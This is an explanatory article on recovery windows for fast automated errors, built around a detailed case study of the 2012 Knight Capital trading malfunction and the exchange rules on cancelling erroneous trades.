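# Recovery windows for machine-speed errors: what the Knight Capital collapse teaches

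## What is a recovery window?

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order setting out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings.

A recovery window is the time from the first wrong action until nobody can correct its effects without unbearable loss. This is a working definition, not a standard term, but safety engineers use a similar concept called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of companies that run industrial plants, defines it as the period between a failure in a process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Process safety time ends with an event, such as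 a tank bursting, while the end of a recovery window is often less definite because it depends on what loss is bearable and for whom. A loss that a large bank absorbs in a quarter can put a small broker out of business, so the same error may leave the bank hours to respond and the broker minutes.

A recovery window starts at the first wrong action, whether or not anybody has noticed it, so an error that runs unseen for twenty minutes uses up twenty minutes of the window. Some actions have effectively no window. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much. Its examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of data that has no backup. The paper is about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases, email or payment systems.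 Knight's trading software was far simpler, but both are automated operators, meaning software that acts on the world without a person approving each action.

### The recovery condition

Recovering from an error takes five steps. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, stop the system and repair the effects. The time all this takes is the response time, and recovery is possible only if it is shorter than the recovery window $W$:

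$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{repair}} < W$$

Suppose a team needs ten minutes to notice a fault, fifteen to find the cause, five to agree on a shutdown, one to carry it out and thirty to clean up. It needs a window of more than 61 minutes. An off switch that worked in one second would save less than a minute, because the other steps take an hour. The team should also plan around its worst-case response time rather than its average. EEMUA adds to its definition that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions, and by that standard a team that usually takes an hour but needs three hours at night has a response time of three hours.

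Researchers who study human error have long split the response into steps. Jambon (1997), in *Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development*, describes the usual division as detection, explanation and recovery. Kontogiannis, in *A systems perspective of managing error recovery and tactical re-planning*, uses detection, diagnosis and correction, and complains that researchers have studied detection almost exclusively and know little about recovery. Engineers who run large internet services add the steps up, much as above. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines "time to mitigate" as the sum of the time to detect a fault, the time to get the right people working on it and the time to fix it.

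The five-step version treats deciding and stopping as separate steps. Deciding is separate because people can know that a system is malfunctioning and still hesitate to switch it off. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Stopping is separate because it can come before diagnosis. Mace (2019), a reliability engineer at Google, uses the term "generic mitigations" for actions that responders can take before they fully understand the root cause. Stopping the system first does not shorten the total time the steps take, but it keeps the harm from growing while responders look for the cause.

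The inequality suggests two remedies straight away. People can make the left side smaller by responding faster, or they can make the right side larger by keeping actions reversible for longer. The third remedy, capping the harm per unit of time, appears once one asks what sets $W$ when an error keeps repeating. Say that the error does harm at a steady rate $r$, and that the most harm the organisation can bear is $B$. Leaving repair aside, the window is then

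$$W = \frac{B}{r}$$

If a firm can survive a loss of $10 million and its software is losing $1 million a minute, it has ten minutes to stop the software. If the software can lose only $100,000 a minute, the firm has a hundred minutes. An exposure limit is a preset, automatically enforced cap on the position or damage a system may build up. If the cap is safely below $B$ and works as intended, the harm stops growing before the window closes, however slowly people respond.

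Taylor (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about running websites in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*. Taylor draws users' happiness as a line that falls during an outage, and notes that the damage is smaller if engineers detect or mitigate the fault sooner, or if the line falls less steeply. These are the first and third remedies. Taylor does not include longer reversibility, perhaps because a website that comes back online has few actions to reverse.

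A recovery window matters a great deal for trades and payments, and it has to be designed in beforehand. Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model cannot reverse a payment that has already settled, but that changing the tools helps, for instance by making them delay irreversible steps. A familiar case is soft delete, which hides data immediately but destroys it only after a set period.

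### Stopping an action and undoing it

A scheduled email illustrates the difference between stopping an action and undoing it. If someone schedules a message for nine tomorrow morning, they can cancel it at any time before then and the recipient will never know it existed. Once the message has been sent, they can no longer cancel it.

After a Gmail user presses "Send", an "Undo" button appears for five seconds by default and thirty at most, according to *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023). The setting that controls this time is called "Send cancellation period", which is a more accurate name than "Undo" because the button stops a message that is still being sent. Once the period ends, there is no other way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

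The sender can still write again. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as a compensable action, like a booked ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. How well it works depends on the mistake. A second email almost completely repairs a wrong meeting time but does very little about a salary list that went to the whole company. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) observe in *Can You Undo It?*, readers may still know what a deleted public message said, so deleting the original may not help much either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command that ran. In its example, cancelling an AI agent's tool call does not remove data that the agent has already copied.

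Stopping an error keeps the harm from growing, while undoing it reduces the harm. A system with an excellent off switch can still fail the recovery condition, because the repair comes after the stop and may be slow, expensive or impossible. If the action is still pending, stopping it is the whole repair. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a near miss in which an engineer submitted a change that would have caused a major outage, then unplugged their own desktop computer before the change could spread.

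### When a trade becomes final

The distinction between stopping and undoing also applies to the stock market, which takes a few terms to explain. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stock. An investor gives it to a broker, a firm that handles orders for customers, and the broker chooses where to send it, as the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) explains. It may go to an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange, or to a market maker, which the SEC's *Market Maker* defines as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. Knight was both a broker and a market maker. At a large firm, a program called an order router takes in orders and sends them to trading venues, often after splitting big orders into smaller ones. Execution is the moment the trade takes place, when a buyer's order meets a seller's at an acceptable price.

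The recovery window for an investor's order closes when the order executes. The SEC's *Tips for Online Investing* (2007) states that "Orders can only be canceled if they have not been executed." The length of the window depends on the type of order. A limit order, which sets the worst price the investor will accept, may sit unfilled for hours, and the investor can cancel it during that time. A market order takes the best price available and, according to the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, generally executes immediately, so the investor has practically no time to cancel it.

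A trade has one more stage, settlement, when the shares officially pass to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's. The SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle* gives the delay between trade and settlement as two business days from 2017 and one since 28 May 2024. In 2012 it was longer than two business days. The delay gives both sides time to deliver what they already owe each other, so it is not a recovery window. Exchanges cancel some mistaken trades under narrow rules. Otherwise, a firm that has bought the wrong shares owns them and has to trade again to get rid of them.

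The firm has to get rid of its position, which can be long or short. A firm with a long position owns the stock and loses money if the price falls. A firm with a short position has sold stock it did not own, usually by borrowing the shares, and must buy them back later. It loses money if the price has risen by then, as the SEC's online investor guide *Stock Purchases and Sales* explains. When Knight's software stopped, the firm was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Because these were different stocks, the two sums did not cancel out, and Knight had to sell the first set and buy back the second.

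Traders call this unwinding. It is compensation in the sense above, because the original trades stand and new ones offset them at the current market price. That price tends to be poor for a large position. The SEC gives the example of an order to buy 1,000 shares at $3.00, where 500 are bought at that price and the other 500 cost more because nobody is offering further shares at $3.00. A firm that must unwind millions of shares has the same problem on a much larger scale. While a fault like Knight's keeps running, each new trade adds to the position and may also make the rest of it more expensive to unwind. The formula assumes a steady rate of harm $r$, but such a firm's real rate can rise as the minutes pass. If it does, the window is shorter than a calculation from the first few minutes would suggest.

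### Why speed matters when each error is small

Knight's errors were individually minor. Its roughly 4 million executions covered about 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares and a $115 loss per trade. A clerk making one such mistake a minute by hand for the same 45 minutes would have cost the firm around $5,000, and probably less, because 45 small trades would hardly have moved prices. The software made nearly 1,500 a second. The SEC wrote that when a firm lacks appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

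Automation also removed human checks that had been part of slower trading. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how most exchange trading in the US worked until about a decade earlier. Customers phoned in their orders, and people wrote them down and passed them to others for execution, confirmation and settlement. At each step, someone who knew the current price looked at the order and could judge whether it contained a mistake. Errors still got through, but there were "ample opportunities" to catch them. Automation did not speed up the people who had to respond when something went wrong. The Chicago Fed recommended automated controls at every step of a trade, with people overseeing them.

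Better testing would prevent some of these faults, but it is unlikely to prevent all of them. The Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 market participants and technology vendors. Every exchange and two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (those that trade with their own money) had seen at least one algorithm run out of control. One firm had two such incidents, and the fix for the first introduced the bug that caused the second.

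A slow error can still be dangerous. One exchange told the same researchers that it could spot a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position gradually. The slower harm lengthens the recovery window, but detection also takes longer because there is no visible disturbance, and that delay may exceed the time gained.

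## What went wrong at Knight Capital, and why did it take 45 minutes to stop?

Knight's order router contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012 an incomplete software update reactivated it, and the router traded for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. The fullest account is the SEC's order of October 2013. Newspaper reports are far less detailed and rely heavily on unnamed sources. No court tested the SEC's findings, because Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them. The order also gives few clock times, and the accounts that do give them disagree.

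### An old function and a reused flag

The router, SMARS, handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. When it received a customer's order (the "parent" order), it sent out one or more smaller "child" orders until the parent was filled. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. The router needed a running count of the shares traded to stop at 1,000.

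Power Peg was an old function inside SMARS. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account whose writer calls it second- or third-hand, describes Power Peg as a tool for manual market making that renewed an order at the same price after each trade. It had a share counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the SMARS code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

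In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme to offer small investors better prices, due to start on 1 August. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange intended the scheme partly to take business away from Knight, which may help explain why Knight wanted to be ready on the first day. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle the scheme's orders and needed a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to mark them. It reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg instead of creating a new one. *The Knight Capital Disaster* attributes this to a shortage of space for new flags in the message format, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

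Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server, as it intended to do. Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different account of the installation, in which an operations engineer ran a script that skipped a server that was down for maintenance and then reported success. It also counts ten servers where the SEC counts eight, so the SEC's version is safer to rely on. If there was such a script, though, a colleague who read only its output would have missed the error too, so a useful second check would have had to look at the servers themselves. According to the same account,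 Knight tested the new function on a live server before the launch, and the test succeeded because that server had the new code.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of the error came an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01 Knight began to receive customer orders for the new scheme to be executed before the opening. As SMARS processed them, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails before the opening that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

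When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the scheme's orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid succession for every parent order it received, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Outsiders could see the effect almost immediately. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports that the New York Stock Exchange's total volume that morning was 12% above the previous seven days' average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The exchange's chief executive told investors that it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software*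 (2012), puts the call at about 9:35. Lecture slides for CITS5501, a university course, say that outside analysts informed Knight's chief information officer at 9:34, but the slides are a second-hand source. Some Knight employees also noticed the flood of orders and sent alarmed messages to their managers.

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem much worse, because those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg, and incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too.

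This was a rollback, which restores a system to an earlier saved state, and it was reasonable to try. The trouble had started on the new code's first day in use, and the previous version had run for years without any such problem. But the previous version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. Staff restored it while customers kept sending the new orders, a combination that had never run on those seven servers. The rollback would have been harmless if Knight had first stopped accepting orders for the new scheme. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened. *The Knight Capital Disaster* claims that the abnormal trading spread to seemingly every stock on the market after the rollback, which does not fit the SEC's total of 154 stocks.

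It is also unclear exactly when the trading stopped, so "about 45 minutes" is as precise as the evidence allows. A press release from the SEC (2013) places the faulty orders in the first 45 minutes after the opening, which implies a stop at about 10:15, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* also says someone used a kill switch at 10:15. The CITS5501 slides say engineers found the cause and shut SMARS down at 9:58. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that the exchange's volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the recent average, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. Knight may have contained part of the fault at 9:58 and the rest later, or a later writer may have mistaken the peak for the shutdown. The sources also disagree about who stopped the trading, since a report quoted by Slashdot says the exchange decided to shut Knight off after calling several times.

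### The damage

By the end, SMARS had turned 212 parent orders from customers into more than 4 million completed trades, or about 19,000 per order. (The SEC's press release refers to 4 million orders, but its formal order makes clear that these were trades.) They covered 154 stocks and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted long and short positions.

Trading on this scale moved prices against Knight, so it bought shares at prices its own buying had inflated and sold others at prices its own selling had depressed. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built up large long positions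 rose by about 4% during the fault, while those in which it built up large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal.

Other traders bore part of the cost. Some got worse prices than they otherwise would have, although others got better ones. Bogousslavsky and colleagues also found that for over a week afterward, large institutions paid more to trade the affected stocks, so the harm to the market lasted much longer than the fault itself.

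Sources differ on Knight's loss, giving $440 million, $457.6 million or $460 million, mainly because they were written at different times and count different things. Knight announced the first figure on 2 August, and Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, calculated that it came to about $10 million a minute. In its quarterly results, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, for a total of $461.1 million before tax. The SEC's "more than $460 million" probably comes from that total, although the SEC describes the whole sum as a loss on the positions. The trading loss alone was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions.

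### Where the 45 minutes went

Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening, so they knew within minutes that something was wrong, but they could not easily see how wrong. The positions were accumulating in the "33 Account", a temporary holding place for trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Staff monitored the account through PMON, a tool that showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits on each account, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

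The 33 Account had a gross position limit of $2 million. If the account held the whole unwanted position, it ended up more than 3,000 times over that limit. At the morning's average rate, the router would have reached the limit in about one second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce it, however good the display. Enforcing the limit required an automatic connection to the router, which Knight had not built.

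Diagnosis probably took much longer. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. *The Knight Capital Disaster* adds that staff first suspected the firm's trading algorithms and shut off the new and experimental ones, while the retail scheme kept running. If so, they spent some of that time shutting off software that worked. The emails sent before the opening included the names of both the router and the faulty function. Someone who had read them and knew what Power Peg was might have saved the others most of the search.

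But the length of the diagnosis mattered only because the router was still trading, so the most important step was the decision to stop it. That decision is also the hardest to reconstruct, because no available account records who first proposed a shutdown or what the objections were. Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident, so its technology staff had no rule for when to disconnect a system. They also had reasons to hesitate. Knight handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting its router would have interrupted service to customers on the day of an important launch. The staff could not be sure how large the loss was, and they may have expected to find the fault at any moment. A rule agreed beforehand would have spared them from weighing all this during the emergency.

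There is little evidence that the shutdown itself was slow. Traders told reporters that firms like Knight normally had a command that halted trading at once, and were baffled that nobody had used it. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him: "On these time scales, that is an eternity." It is unclear whether Knight had such a command for SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS in response to the router's own abnormal behaviour, but a command could have existed without them. If it did, nearly all of the 45 minutes went on working out what was happening and deciding what to do.

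The SEC lists several inexpensive measures that could have prevented the accident, such as a second technician's check, a system for monitoring the emails and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects to this reasoning, quoting the safety researcher Dekker's argument that listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. The objection applies best to the emails. The 97 messages look like warnings to a reader who knows what Power Peg was about to do, but they were of a routine type that Knight's staff ignored every day. The objection applies less to the missing automatic limits. An order block works regardless of how anyone understands the situation at the time, so its absence needs no psychological explanation.

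### Controls in the wrong place

Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders acted before an order reached SMARS, but the fault arose inside SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine customer orders and contained no errors. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have revealed the problem very quickly, because thousands of orders were coming out for every one that went in.

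One control did apply to child orders. It prevented SMARS from selling at more than 9.5% below the best price buyers were offering when the parent order arrived, or buying at more than 9.5% above the best price sellers were asking at that time. It did not block orders at ordinary prices, however many SMARS sent. It also exempted orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 parent orders.

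Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count orders that were still outstanding. The firm as a whole had no capital threshold that would automatically block further orders. Knight had built something similar in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. It had not applied the idea to the router, perhaps because a router carries out other people's decisions and does not look like a source of risk.

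Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before, when a new SEC rule on market access took effect. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but this kind of review cannot find missing controls. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not block an order.

### The warning in October 2011

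In October 2011, ten months before the collapse, Knight had a similar but smaller accident. It used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and when trading began on Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, equal to more than a quarter of the $26.9 million it had earned in the previous three months.

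Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after it received an execution, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The second change was an automatic stop, which SMARS lacked, but Knight applied it only to the system that had failed. It did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC found that Knight had reacted "narrowly", with changes meant only to prevent the exact same problem from happening again. The same desk had further erroneous trades in the months before July 2012.

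The two losses also show how much the response time mattered. At its average rate on 1 August, SMARS lost $7.5 million about every 45 seconds. If an automatic limit had stopped it after the first minute, Knight would probably have had another loss it could afford, like the one in October. The loss might have been even smaller, because the volume figures suggest that the faulty trading was still building up in the first minute.

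### Was it a normal accident?

Sociologists have asked whether better management could have prevented such a collapse. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews with market participants and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm. They start from the "normal accident" theory that Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. Coupling is tight when one part's output feeds directly into the next, leaving people little time to intervene.

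Min and Borch argue that automated markets have both properties, and they treat Knight as an example of an accident at a single firm. The details fit their argument. A counter that programmers moved in 2005, a flag that others reused in 2012 and a server that a technician missed were each harmless alone. Together they produced a system that could not stop buying and selling, and markets filled its orders too quickly for people to step in. The rollback, which was meant as a safety measure, set off another interaction that nobody expected.

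Perrow's pessimism fits this case less well. He held that such accidents happen whatever organisations do, while the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented this one. Both can be right, because each fault was easy to fix for anyone who knew about it, but a large firm has thousands of possible faults and cannot know which ones will combine. That favours controls that work whatever the cause, such as a cap on the firm's total position, over longer checklists of known faults.

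A rival school of researchers studies "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. They attribute this record to habits such as constantly looking for small failures and refusing to accept simple explanations of them. By that standard Knight responded poorly to the October 2011 incident, because it treated it as a problem with test data and did not investigate further.

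Min and Borch present Tyler Capital as a firm with these habits. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables carrying its high-speed connection to Chicago. Tyler's trading system, in a data centre next to the exchange, kept working normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. An automatic alert started a planned procedure under the head of trading, who tried a slower manual tool, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch. Tyler stopped trading because staff could not monitor the system properly, even though it had lost no money and the software had made no error. Knight kept trading for about 45 minutes while its growing positions were visible.

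Even so, Tyler took almost 30 minutes to stop. Min and Borch compare this with Knight's 45 minutes and conclude that good organisation may need "comprehensive automated backing" to prevent disasters. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to Tyler, because most firms would probably react much faster to a critical failure than to a lost connection. Still, Tyler had an alert, a plan and a person in charge, and it needed half an hour to assess the risk and agree on what to do. At $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time.

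Min and Borch do not think careful firms are enough either. If many firms withdraw from the market at once, each for sensible reasons, they can make a crash worse.

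## Why could Knight not cancel the trades?

When the router stopped, Knight could still cancel any orders that nobody had filled. For the 4 million trades that had already executed, it could ask the other party to agree to a cancellation, ask the exchange to cancel the trade, or accept the trade and unwind the position. A trader who had sold shares to Knight at an inflated price had no reason to agree. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled trades in only six stocks, because nearly all of Knight's trades were at prices too close to normal to qualify. Knight had to accept the remaining trades and unwind the positions.

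### The clearly erroneous rule in 2012

An exchange can cancel a trade under a clearly erroneous rule if the trade's price was far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. Whether anyone intended the trade hardly matters. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2009), which covers changes to the NYSE's version of the rule, gives the example of a customer who wants 1,000 shares of a $10 stock but orders 10,000 by mistake. The order uses up the cheaper offers first and fills in ten lots of 1,000, at prices rising from $10.00 to $11.80. The threshold for a stock at that price is 10%, so the customer can request a review of the five lots at $11.00 or more. The other five stand, even though the customer wanted only one of them.

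The thresholds that applied on 1 August 2012 came from amendments that the NYSE and other exchanges had adopted in 2010. During regular trading hours they were:

| Event | Minimum distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Stock at $25 or less | 10% |
| Stock above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Stock above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% |

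The last row was a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many US stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, but they chose that figure afterwards, so traders did not know until then which trades would stand. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) therefore approved fixed thresholds and took away much of the exchanges' discretion.

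Two of the changes removed arguments Knight might have used. Exchange officials could still take a system malfunction into account, but only in events involving fewer than five stocks. A separate clause had let them cancel trades after a malfunction in the "use or operation" of an exchange's systems, or in "extraordinary market conditions". The exchanges deleted the words "use or" and the reference to market conditions. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Amend BATS Rule 11.17* (2010) explains that the amended clause covers failures of the exchange's own systems but not of its users' systems. Knight's router was a user's system, so the clause did not apply to it.

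The rule also gave a firm 30 minutes after a trade to request a review, or 60 if the price was extreme, and required it to explain why it thought the trade was erroneous. For Knight's first trades the ordinary deadline was 10:00, when its staff had only just stopped the router or were still looking for the fault. The deadline made little difference, because the exchanges reviewed trades on their own initiative when an event involved 20 or more stocks. Firms could not appeal the rulings, which the exchanges normally had to make within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, and at the latest before trading opened the next day.

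### Six stocks out of 154

The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them, at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) also lists six stocks, with the cut-off price for each. *The Knight Fiasco* (Pisani, 2012) reports that the exchange announced that evening that "no additional symbols will be considered for review". Six stocks is about 4% of the 154 in the SEC's later count. The number of cancelled trades is unclear.

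One of the six was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76 during the fault, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The cut-off was $4.68, which implies a reference price of $3.60. The exchange could cancel a purchase at $14.76, about four times the reference price, but not one at $4.60, which was 28% above it, so Knight would have had to keep a share for which it had overpaid by a dollar. If Wizzard had been the only stock affected, the threshold would have been 10% and the cut-off $3.96, and the exchange could have cancelled both trades.

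The rule therefore made trades from a large error harder to cancel than trades from a small one. The exchanges argued that an event on that scale involves so many trades that the market needs "immediate finality". An investment industry group warned in 2010 that a trader could exploit the sudden jump in the threshold by deliberately disturbing one more stock to push an event into the 30% category. The SEC replied that it would prosecute manipulation.

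A lower threshold would have helped Knight but probably would not have prevented a serious loss. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for most of the trading. Even at a 10% threshold, most of the 154 stocks would probably have had no cancelled trades. Bogousslavsky and colleagues put the price move at only about 4% in the stocks where Knight built up large positions. The six stocks with cancelled trades were also low-priced, with every cut-off below $6, and probably made up little of the $6.65 billion position. Knight's software had also traded General Electric, Citigroup and Ford, and the exchange cancelled none of those trades.

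### Schapiro's refusal

Knight asked the SEC for an exemption from the rule, but SEC chair Mary Schapiro refused. An Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) dates the request to the weekend after the collapse, but Knight had announced on 2 August that it had already traded out of the position, so the request may have come earlier. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he respected the decision but wanted more flexibility: "This was an error, by any definition this was an error."

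Schapiro gave two reasons. Within days of the collapse, she said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clearly defined rules on cancelling trades had given "the marketplace certainty". Later that year she told an industry conference that there had been no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes broadly through the markets", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. She thought firms had to be able to bear such costs themselves.

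A decade earlier, officials had agreed to void a set of mistaken trades by Knight. A bug had sold 940,000 of the firm's own shares at an average of $0.83, when they had last closed at $6.35, as WatersTechnology's *Technology Bug Bites Knight* reported at the time. The tougher rules introduced after the flash crash explain only part of the difference, though a Bloomberg story quoted by the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012) presents them as the reason. The earlier trades involved a single stock and were 87% below its last closing price, so they would very probably have qualified for cancellation under the 2012 rule too.

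Under the old rules, Knight might have had a case for cancelling the trades, because an official could have treated the morning of 1 August as "extraordinary market conditions". The amendments were formally a pilot and needed regular renewal. When the NYSE asked for an extension in January 2012, about six months before Knight's fault, it noted that without an extension it would have greater discretion than other exchanges to cancel trades (Federal Register, 2012).

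### Should the exchanges have cancelled more?

The best argument against wider cancellation is that Knight's counterparties had already acted on the trades. Suppose a market maker sold Knight 1,000 shares at $20.80 and immediately bought 1,000 from someone else at $20.70, making $100. If the exchange cancels the sale to Knight, the market maker is left with 1,000 shares it didn't want. Once the price returns to $20.00, the market maker has lost $700 because of a fault in another firm's software. Someone who bought from the market maker or sold to it may also have made further trades. With 4 million trades, nobody could have traced all the consequences before the next morning.

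Uncertainty about cancellation also does harm. Getco, a Chicago trading firm, told the SEC in 2010 that traders who do not know which trades will stand may stop trading until they find out, or hedge positions they might not have. Either reaction can make a volatile market worse.

The SEC described cancellation as an "extreme step", suitable for prices so far from the market that both parties should have realised something was wrong. Someone who sold Wizzard shares at $14.76 had reason to be suspicious, but someone who sold a $20 stock at $20.80 did not, since stocks move by 4% for many reasons.

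If exchanges cancelled more erroneous trades, firms would also have less reason to pay for the testing and automatic limits that prevent errors. A firm could even profit from its errors by asking to cancel only the trades that lost money.

Still, Joyce was right that the trades were obviously unintended. Much of Knight's loss was other traders' gain, and it is hard to see what they had done to deserve it. Letting the trades stand also endangered a firm that handled around a tenth of US stock trading, and the customers who relied on it. Fixed percentages are also crude, because a purchase at 29% above the reference price is not importantly different from one at 31%. In a July 2010 letter to the SEC, Knight itself had called for a "principles-based approach" instead of numerical thresholds, especially for thinly traded stocks and for sudden news.

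Knight, Getco and two other firms also suggested a compromise in 2010, in which erroneous trades would stand but their prices would be moved back into line with the market. This would have dealt with the uncertainty, because traders would have kept the positions they thought they had, but it would not have settled who pays. If the exchange changed the price of the market maker's sale from $20.80 to $20.00, the market maker would have no unwanted shares but would still lose $700 on shares it had bought at $20.70.

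The case for finality seems stronger than the case for cancellation when trades were made at ordinary prices, as nearly all of Knight's were. Cancelling them would have harmed counterparties in ways they could neither predict nor avoid, whereas Knight could have prevented the episode with an automatic limit. The threat to the wider market would have been a better reason for an exception if nobody had been willing to rescue the firm.

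### Unwinding, rescue and merger

Knight had good reasons to unwind quickly. It had to pay for about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and deliver about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold, and in 2012 both were due three business days after the trade. The SEC found that Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares it sold short, as the rules require, so it still had to find shares to deliver. It also had "significant net capital problems". Brokers must hold a minimum amount of capital against their risks, and Knight's losses were reducing its capital while its positions added to its risk.

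Knight had closed the whole position by the next day, and a rough calculation suggests that doing so quickly added to the loss. If Knight's own trading had moved prices by 4% and they had then returned to their earlier levels, it would have lost about $266 million on a $6.65 billion position. It actually lost $457.6 million. Some of the difference may come from shares that the router bought and sold again during the fault, but some was probably the cost of closing the position quickly.

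The loss was larger than Knight's revenue in the previous quarter, which Popper put at $289 million. Knight's share price fell 32% on 1 August and another 63% the next day, to $2.58. Several customers stopped sending it orders, which threatened the business it needed to earn the money back. The brokerage E-Trade resumed sending orders on Monday 6 August, but another, Ditto Trade, still had not.

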